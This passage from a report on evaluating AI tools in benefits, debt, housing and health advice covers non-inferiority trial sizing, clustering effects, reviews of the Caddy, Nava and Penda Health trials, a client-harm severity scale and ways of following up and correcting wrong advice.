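| *p* | Expected error rate in both groups | 8% |
| *M* (the margin) | Largest increase in the error rate that the service would accept | 2 points |
| One-sided 5% significance | If the AI service is really 2 points worse, the trial has a 5% chance of passing it anyway | *z*₁ = 1.645 |
| 80% power | If the two services are really equal, the trial has an 80% chance of passing the AI service | *z*₂ = 0.842 |

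The test is one-sided because it guards only against passing a service that is too much worse. With these values, *n* is 6.18 × 0.1472 / 0.0004, or about 2,280 answers in each group.

That is enough only if answers are independent, which answers from the same adviser are not. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between advisers. At an average error rate of 8%, even a ρ of 0.02 means that advisers' own error rates typically differ from the average by nearly 4 points, so 4% and 12% would both be ordinary. As in a known-error test, the required number of answers is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of answers per adviser. With 50 answers per adviser, the design effect is 1.98, and the trial needs about 4,500 answers per group from 90 advisers.

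| Graded answers per adviser | Design effect | Answers per group | Advisers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2,690 | 269 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 4,500 | 90 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 11,330 | 57 |

A trial needs fewer graded answers in total if it includes more advisers and grades fewer answers from each. The same calculation applies to a trial that assigns whole offices. If ρ were also 0.02 between offices, that trial would need at least 46 offices in each group, however many answers experts graded from each office. The required sample size is sensitive to ρ, which few advice services have measured. If ρ were 0.05, the trial with 50 answers per adviser would need about 7,850 answers per group. A pilot or old file reviews can provide an estimate of ρ.

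Suppose experts find 360 wrong answers out of 4,500 without AI and 374 out of 4,500 with it. The increase is 0.3 percentage points, and the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval, allowing for clustering, is about 1.6 points. The AI service passes because this is below 2 points. It would have failed if the increase had been more than about 0.7 points.

Grading those 9,000 answers once each, at ten minutes an answer, would take one expert 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. That is too much for a single charity but may be feasible for a national network or a government department that plans to use the tool everywhere.

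#### Defending the margin

A two-point margin allows a quarter more errors, or up to 200 more wrong answers in every 10,000. The evaluator needs to justify that by a gain for clients rather than by the cost of a smaller margin, even though halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. The invented advice line gave 123 more callers a correct answer and 27 more a wrong one, which might justify two points. If the tool saves staff time but nobody gets advice sooner, clients gain nothing in return and the margin should be close to zero.

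Serious errors need their own margin. If a tenth of answers concern time limits, the error rate on those answers could rise from 8% to 20% while the overall rate rose by only 1.2 points. The evaluator should ask people who have used the service what they would accept, then publish both margins before the trial begins.

Each later version of the tool should also be compared with advice given without AI. If each version's error rate only has to be within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, four upgrades could raise it from 8% to 16% even if every version passed its trial.

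A tool is also more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial if the trial is run carelessly. When control staff borrow the tool, the two groups' results become more alike. In a non-inferiority trial this hides harm, whereas in most trials it hides benefits, which gives the tool's developers a reason to prevent it. If the tool's answers are 2.4 points worse but a fifth of the control group's answers also come from it, the measured gap shrinks to 1.9 points, which is inside the margin. The gap also shrinks when staff who were given the tool don't use it, or when graders are inattentive. The evaluator should therefore report how often each group used the tool, and repeat the analysis with only the staff who kept to their assigned way of working.

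### What Caddy's trial compared

DSIT, UKAuthority and Stanford Law School do not specify whether Caddy's randomised trial assigned calls, advisers or offices, or how many advisers took part. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices. The Incubator's 2025 post links to a full evaluation report for another of its tools, Consult, but for Caddy it links only to a page with "some details of its evaluation".

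The missing detail, whether the trial assigned offices or individual advisers, matters a good deal. If it assigned offices, there were probably three in each group. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02, three offices can provide no more information than 150 independent answers (3 / 0.02), so the trial's 1,000 or more calls would be much weaker evidence than they seem. If it assigned advisers within offices, those without Caddy may have shared supervisors with those who had it.

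The public evidence doesn't establish whether clients got better or worse advice with Caddy than without it. The published studies compare advisers' opinions, and none of the accounts gives an error rate for the control group's answers.

### Nava's pilot in Los Angeles

Nava, an American company that builds digital services for government, evaluated its benefits chatbot in two ways. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports the headline finding that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. That figure comes from one of these evaluations, a simulated test in which 125 caseworkers answered questions from invented clients. The gain is relative, so from the unaided score of 49% it would mean about 20 percentage points. Its size depends on how accurate the researchers chose to make the chatbot's suggestions.

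The other evaluation was a live 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week. Use declined over time. When asked whether they would recommend it, 40% were enthusiastic. The Net Promoter Score (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of detractors) was 11, so about 29% were detractors. Evidence that the tool made caseworkers' jobs less burdensome was "promising but inconclusive", because the groups were small and few people answered the final survey. The published summary gives no accuracy figure from the pilot and no outcomes for clients.

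The pilot's comparison group was not chosen at random. Chen and colleagues found that sites with rapid intake used the chatbot more than sites that work with the same clients for months. If a comparison group has a different mix of these sites, any difference in results may come from the type of work rather than the chatbot. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers check benefits only once or twice a month and forget that the tool exists, while others feel they already know the answer. Comparing caseworkers who use the tool with those who don't would therefore be no better, because the two groups are likely to differ in other ways.

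*Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's library entry on the evaluation, presents the 40% gain as a joint finding of the randomised test and the live pilot. Someone who read only that entry could mistakenly conclude that caseworkers had become 40% more accurate with real clients. The entry also reports that the tool "reduced learning costs", a result Nava's own team had called inconclusive.

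### Two trials in Nairobi

Researchers at Penda Health ran randomised comparisons in live work and had independent experts grade the results, which is rare. The AI there checks the clinician's work, whereas in a service like Caddy a supervisor checks the AI's drafts. A clinician who ignores a correct alert does no worse than without the AI, but a supervisor who approves a wrong draft may pass on an error she would not have made herself. The Penda research is therefore more useful for designing a trial than for predicting what reviewed drafting would achieve.

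In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The 16% fall in diagnostic errors and 13% fall in treatment errors are relative. Korom and colleagues also give the number of visits needed to prevent one error, so we can calculate that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. With the tool, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

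Visits in the study took a median of 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without, so a busy clinic might have treated fewer people, though more accurately. An advice service could face the same trade-off. The doctors graded written records, which were longer when clinicians had the tool, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better note-taking. Experts who grade advice from case notes could also mistake better notes for better advice.

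A second trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not.

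After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the difference probably reversed because clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. The earlier study assigned clinicians separately within each clinic, which makes such imbalances less likely.

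During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, and 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups. Agweyu and colleagues note that any such mixing would make the groups look more alike.

The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, calls the tool safe, as does the paper's abstract. But the paper's discussion warns against treating the absence of a difference as proof of equal safety, because the researchers had set no non-inferiority margin for safety and the trial was too small to detect rare harms. They had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

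## Measuring harm to clients

Experts rated the Nairobi clinicians' decisions as better with the AI tool, but patients recovered at about the same rate with or without it. Advice services can expect a similar gap between the quality of their answers and what happens to clients. Many wrong answers do the client no harm, but a wrong answer about an eviction can lead to a family losing its home.

### What clients can lose

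| Loss | Example | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A client pays a debt that was too old for the creditor to enforce in court. | Often never, because the client thinks the payment was necessary |
| Missed deadline | The woman with the six-week-old letter does not challenge the decision. | When the last date for a late request passes |
| Housing | A tenant moves out because an adviser wrongly said the landlord's notice was valid. | Within weeks |
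| Health | A patient with signs of a blood clot follows advice to rest at home. | Within hours or days |
| Benefit never claimed | A carer wrongly hears that her part-time wage rules out a carer's benefit. | Often never |
| Delay | A client waits three weeks for an appointment with the wrong agency. | At the appointment |

One error can cause several of these losses, so an evaluator should count each client once, under the most serious loss. A missed deadline costs the client only the value of the lost right. If experts think the woman's challenge had a 60% chance of winning her £4,000, her expected loss is £2,400.

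### A severity scale

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about UK government departments and the NHS in England. Its *Financial remedy* (2018, updated September 2026) sets out six levels of injustice. They run from brief annoyance, which merits an apology, to irreversible harm such as an avoidable death, for which the Ombudsman recommends £12,500 or more. These sums do not give the full cost of bad advice, because they cover only non-financial loss, such as distress. The Ombudsman asks the organisation to repay lost money separately.

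The questions behind the levels are more useful to an advice service than the levels themselves. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Our guidance on financial remedy* tells caseworkers to consider how long the effects lasted, whether the person will fully recover, and whether poor health or homelessness makes the person particularly vulnerable. The service could adapt these questions into a scale that includes financial loss.

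| Level | Size of the loss | Can the client reverse it? | Client's means to recover | Advice example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slight | A few hours or pounds | Yes, within days | Anyone could absorb it | A client brings the wrong document and has to make a second trip. |
| 2. Moderate | Up to a month of delay or hardship | Yes, with some effort | Savings, family or an adviser can cover the gap | A claim starts three weeks late, and the department later backdates it. |
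| 3. Serious | Months of income, or new debt | Partly | The client has to borrow or go without | The woman loses five months of disability benefit. |
| 4. Severe | A home, or lasting damage to health or livelihood | Only over years | The client needs substantial help | A family misses a court date and loses its tenancy. |
| 5. Irreversible | Death or permanent disability | No | None would be enough | A patient with signs of a blood clot rests at home, as advised, and dies. |

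Assessors should rate a loss by its effect on the client who suffered it. Losing £300 is a level 2 loss for someone with savings, but level 3 for someone who then falls behind with the rent. The service should report how many clients fall at each level rather than an average, because an average treats harms as if enough second trips could equal a lost home.

### Experts' ratings of possible harm

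In an early study of AI-drafted replies, *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), doctors rated how much harm each draft could do. GPT-4 invented 100 cancer patients, each with a question, and an oncologist edited these for realism. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 messages in their own words, then edited drafts and rated them. Two oncologists rated each of 56 drafts, and one rated each of the other 44, for a total of 156 ratings.

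The oncologists judged that the draft risked severe harm in 11 ratings (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about the urgency of the patient's condition or failed to convey it. Medical Xpress' *Research identifies pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* adds that the oncologists found the draft acceptable to send unedited in 58.3% of cases. The published article does not include that figure and leaves the full survey results to a supplement.

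Accounts of the study report its main figure differently. Medical Xpress applies the 7.1% to drafts that "could pose a risk to the patient", without the word "severe". *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, from the researchers' Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program, gives 7.7%, which matches the 12 ratings of severe harm or death. Both present a share of ratings as a share of drafts. The 12 ratings could concern as few as six drafts, if pairs of oncologists agreed, or as many as 12. The study does not report how often two oncologists agreed about harm.

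The ratings also cover only unedited drafts. Editing may have removed some of the danger, but the edited replies stayed close to the drafts. They averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for replies the oncologists wrote themselves. The oncologists also agreed with each other more about clinical content when they started from a draft (average kappa 0.52, compared with 0.10 without one). Chen and colleagues suspect the oncologists were adopting the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording. If so, some edited replies probably underplayed emergencies, as the drafts had.

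GPT-4 is now an old model and the patients were invented, so the 7% is not a reliable guide to a current service. An advice service can still use the method by having two experts separately rate each wrong answer on the severity scale and estimate how likely the loss is, then publishing how often the two agreed.

Such ratings are rough even when experts take care. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a 2023 study of medical question answering, raters estimated the severity and likelihood of harm, assuming that someone might act on each answer. The researchers call these estimates subjective and note that doctors' ratings vary substantially even for harm that occurs during ordinary care.

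### Why possible harm is not observed harm

A dangerous answer does no harm if the client ignores it, a colleague corrects it or the client is lucky. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined this at Penda Health in 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get the AI's advice. A panel of doctors reviewed the records of 1,469 visits.

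| | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI gave potentially harmful advice | 115 (7.8%) |
| Clinician's final notes followed it, fully or partly | 67 (4.6%) |
| Follow-up found that the patient came to harm as a result | 0 |

Finding no harm among 67 patients is reassuring, but by the rule of three it is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 4.5%, even if the follow-up would have detected every case.

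The figure of 115 may also overstate the danger. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases that the panel called major. The researchers audited the major cases and found that many were matters of judgement. In most of them, the AI had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes, and it did not harm patients who would have received the same treatment without it.

Agweyu and colleagues also counted prevented risks. In 118 visits, after seeing the AI's advice, the clinician changed the notes in a way that fully or partly removed a danger. Recording only the 67 harmful changes would have made the tool seem only harmful. But the tool did much less good than it could have, since clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and, by the researchers' count, only 22% of the beneficial advice.

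### From 680 wrong answers to 122 harmed clients

The advice network in the section on estimating error rates gave 10,000 answers, of which an estimated 680 were wrong. To estimate how many clients these errors harmed, an evaluator needs to know how many clients acted on a wrong answer and how many of those lost something. The shares below and the 8% error rate without AI are assumptions, and each answer goes to a different client.

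| Step | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong (6.8% estimated, 8% assumed) | 680 | 800 |
| Client acts on the wrong answer (60% assumed) | 408 | 480 |
| Acting on it causes a loss (30% assumed) | 122 | 144 |

About 122 clients are worse off than if they had received correct advice. Some of them would have received the same wrong answer without AI, so by this report's definition the AI service did not harm them. If 50 of them would have been worse off either way, the AI service harms 72 clients and spares 94 others. Comparing the totals with and without AI shows only the net effect, which is 22 fewer clients worse off.

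The estimated number of clients harmed depends more on the assumptions than on the error estimate. If 40% of clients who receive a wrong answer act on it, and 20% of those are harmed as a result, the estimate is 54 clients. If the shares are 80% and 50%, it is 272.

Surveying clients at random would do little to narrow this range. A survey of 500 would find about six harmed clients, giving a 95% interval of about 55 to 260 per 10,000.

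Detecting the difference between the two services is harder still. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of clients harmed, the number of clients needed in each arm of a trial is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 is for 80% power. With harm rates of 1.22% and 1.44%, *n* is about 44,000 clients per arm, before any allowance for clients who share an adviser. Detecting the difference in error rates, 6.8% against 8%, would take about 7,500 graded answers per arm. A trial limited to subjects where harm is five times as common in both arms would need about 8,400 clients per arm, which a large network might manage.

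Most services would learn more by following up on the wrong answers their graders find. Four quarters of grading would find about 88 wrong answers. Contacting the clients who received them would show what share acted on the advice, give or take about 10 percentage points, and would identify about 16 who lost something. The network should also contact some clients whose answers were correct, because people sometimes lose money or a home even after good advice.

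The total number of clients harmed can also fall while the number severely harmed rises. Suppose the 144 clients harmed without AI include 12 at level 3 or above, and the 122 harmed with AI include 17. No affordable trial could establish whether a difference of five cases was due to chance, so a service should investigate every severe case individually to find out what went wrong.

### Ways to find out what happened

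| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | What the client did and what followed | Clients who don't answer, and losses the client doesn't know about |
| Case-file review | Errors, and losses the adviser recorded | Anything after the file closes |
| Mystery shopping | The answer a client with known facts receives | Actual losses, because the client is invented |
| Complaints | Serious failures that clients noticed | Clients who never learn that the advice was wrong |
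| Appeals | Whether a challenged decision stood | Clients whom wrong advice stopped from appealing |
| Linked official records | Benefit awards, court orders and homelessness cases for very many people | Losses that no office records, and their cause |

Of these methods, only call-backs can show whether a client acted on the advice and why. Many services already survey clients, though usually about satisfaction. Citizens Advice's *Client satisfaction* describes a survey offered at the end of calls to its consumer service for one working week a month, and later interviews by a market research company. The woman who is wrongly told she is too late could give a kind adviser full marks in both. To measure harm, the person calling back would wait until the relevant deadline had passed, then ask what she did, when she did it and what the department decided.

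People who have lost a home or had their phone cut off are harder to reach. If harmed clients are half as likely to answer, the 500 clients surveyed would include about three harmed clients instead of six. The service should record a second contact, such as a relative, when it gives the advice, and report how many clients it failed to reach.

Case-file reviewers in debt advice already separate an error from its consequences. The Money and Pensions Service is a public body that funds debt advice. Its *Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024) gives assessors three grades for an unmet standard: no evidence of impact, impact without financial loss or harm, and actual financial loss or harm. An evaluator could use these grades alongside the severity scale. But "no evidence" may mean only that the adviser closed the file before anything happened. The Scottish Legal Aid Board's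 *Criminal Peer Reviewers Guidelines* (2023) provide a separate mark for criteria that reviewers cannot assess because the file lacks information. A review of harm needs the same option so that reviewers don't mistake missing information for a good result.

Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as harm. The Money and Pensions Service's *Calibration Guidance* (2022), written for a trial period, allowed overall scores from an advice provider's assessors to differ by up to 5% from those of independent assessors. Harm is so rare that the two groups could disagree about every serious case and still stay within that limit. Under the guidance, cases of possible harm are therefore sent for discussion even when the scores are close.

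A mystery shopper calls with a prepared story to which experts already know the right answer. The call tests the whole service, including how the adviser rewords a reviewed draft. It can show which potentially severe errors get through, but not any actual loss, because the shopper is not a real client. Each call also takes time away from real clients, so a service should reserve the method for rare and dangerous subjects.

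Appeals are a poor measure of the quality of advice, because a tribunal that overturns a decision finds fault with the department, not the adviser. The woman's case would also never reach a tribunal, because she was wrongly advised not to challenge the decision.

Only linked records can realistically cover tens of thousands of clients. A network with a lawful basis for sharing the data could match its clients to benefit awards or court orders. The records would not show why a client has no award. The client may have been ineligible, not applied or received bad advice. Linked records therefore work best in a randomised trial, where differences between clients should balance out across the groups.

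### Two trials of debt advice

Researchers struggled to measure what advice does for clients even before AI. Pleasence and Balmer (2007), in *Changing Fortunes*, recruited 402 people with debt problems at 16 Jobcentres in England and Wales and offered advice to a randomly chosen group. Only 234 remained in the trial after 20 weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they had resolved their debts, though people offered advice were significantly more likely to describe their finances as better than at the start.

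This result doesn't show that debt advice fails, because the trial could have missed a large benefit. If the 234 people were split evenly between the two groups and 30% of those without the offer had resolved their debts, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise to about 48% or more. The trial also tested the offer of advice rather than the advice itself, and Pleasence and Balmer warn that few people are likely to take up such offers. If a third of people accepted, the advice would have had to raise their success rate by more than 50 percentage points to produce that rise.

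A larger study found an even wider gap between how people felt and what they owed. In *Investigating the Role of Debt Advice on Borrowers' Well-being*, Fumagalli, Lynn and Muñoz-Bugarin (2021) sent letters, emails and texts to a random group of over-indebted people in Britain, encouraging them to seek advice. Those people later reported higher well-being, but also larger debts and more financial difficulties. The messages led more of them to consult friends and family, but no more of them to see a professional adviser, so the study cannot show the effect of professional advice. It does show that whether clients feel better off is not a reliable measure of what they owe.

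That study also lost most of its participants. Of 1,939 people, 1,081 gave a second interview. The survey company changed before the third, and 298 people would not let the researchers pass on their contact details, which left 783. An evaluator who plans to follow clients for a year should get their permission at the start to share their contact details with any new survey company.

### Counting homelessness duties

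The trial of a public housing chatbot in Southwark, London, avoids this problem by using an outcome that the council already has to record. According to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*, the council identifies residents who could benefit, and half of them, chosen at random, are offered a chatbot called Housing Helper. The other half receive the usual services. Recruitment had not begun in February 2026, and the centre expects final results in spring 2027. Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention* gives the trial's size as about 9,000 households.

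The study of the Housing Helper chatbot uses the number of homelessness duties the council owes as its outcome. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) explains that the researchers hope to see fewer duties because the chatbot should reach people before a crisis. But Housing Helper also drafts letters to the council. A tenant who learns from it that the council must help her may apply when she would otherwise have slept on a friend's sofa, and the council then records a duty even though she is better off. The researchers could check for this by comparing how many people in each group apply, how early they apply and how many end up in temporary accommodation.

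Even 9,000 households may be too few. If the council would normally owe a duty to 5% of them, the smallest fall the trial could reliably detect would be to about 3.8%. If only a quarter of those offered the chatbot use it, the chatbot would have to prevent nearly every case among its users to produce that fall. A null result would then be weak evidence about whether the chatbot helps the people who use it. The trial also has no staff reviewer between the AI and the resident, so its results won't apply directly to a service like Caddy.

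### When some clients are harmed more

Average results can hide poor results for one group of clients. Suppose 1,000 of the network's 10,000 clients speak limited English, and they get wrong answers more often because the questions advisers type for them leave out details. These clients are also less able to check the answers elsewhere.

| | Limited English | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
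| Wrong answers | 120 (12%) | 560 (6.2%) |
| Wrong answers that cause a loss | 32% | 15% |
| Clients harmed | 38 (3.8%) | 84 (0.9%) |

The total is still 122, but wrong advice harms clients with limited English four times as often. A random sample of 300 answers would include about 30 answers to these clients, three or four of them wrong, so the network would have to sample this group more heavily to notice the difference. The same applies to disabled clients, people without internet access and anyone else who may find a wrong answer harder to question.

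Measuring harm to clients is partly a regulatory requirement in UK debt advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the sector, has written to debt advice firms requiring them to monitor for groups of customers with poor outcomes and act to put those outcomes right.

### Losses that faster help prevents

Suppose 1,000 of the network's clients face a deadline within the month, and the AI tool shortens the queue enough to cut the share who miss it while waiting from 3% to 1%. That spares 20 people, almost as many as the 22 spared by the lower error rate. If the tool had instead raised the error rate from 6.8% to 8%, the number of people harmed would nearly have matched the number spared, though the harms caused could have been very different from the harms avoided.

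To credit a service with gains from faster answers, an evaluator needs the dates when each client first asked for help, got the final answer, acted, and reached their deadline. A shorter wait counts as a gain only if it changed what happened to the client. For example, a client with nine months left to appeal loses nothing by waiting two more days.

### Correcting wrong advice once found

An evaluator who finds a wrong answer may be the only person who knows that a client is about to lose money because of it. The service should decide before grading begins who will contact the client and how quickly. In its consumer service, Citizens Advice already treats a partner organisation's report that the recorded legal advice is incorrect as urgent feedback that needs immediate attention.

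FCA guidance places a wider obligation on debt advice firms: a firm that finds it has harmed customers must act in good faith to put things right, which includes considering compensation. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.10 Redress or other appropriate action* (2023) covers cases in which no customer has complained. Benefits and housing advice fall outside these rules, but a client who lost a benefit through bad advice needs the mistake corrected just as much.

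In the woman's case, the adviser should ring her, admit the mistake and help her make the late request, which the Department for Work and Pensions can accept until September 2027. For clients who have already lost money, the department's staff guide, *Financial redress for maladministration*, lists the possible remedies: an apology, an explanation, putting things right, a payment, or any combination of these.

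The network found 22 wrong answers in its sample of 300, which leaves about 658 unidentified. Some of these will share a cause with the 22. If one supervisor misunderstood a rule, the network can search every draft she approved on that subject, and if a source page was out of date, it can find every draft that linked to it. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy* likewise calls for remedies, where appropriate, for other people who suffered from the same failing. There is a precedent in debt advice, where a review in 2014–15 found very poor advice and, according to the FCA, led firms to re-examine past cases and take remedial action.

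The network could also reach more clients before a one-month deadline passes if it graded weekly rather than at the end of each quarter.

Correcting wrong answers also lowers the measured harm, because a client who gets the right answer in time avoids the loss the evaluator set out to count. Leaving a mistake uncorrected to measure its effects would be indefensible. For each wrong answer, the service should instead record whether the client had already acted on it, what they had lost by then, and what experts think they would have lost without the correction. In a trial, experts should grade both groups' answers after the same delay, because otherwise the group whose errors are found sooner would appear to suffer less harm.
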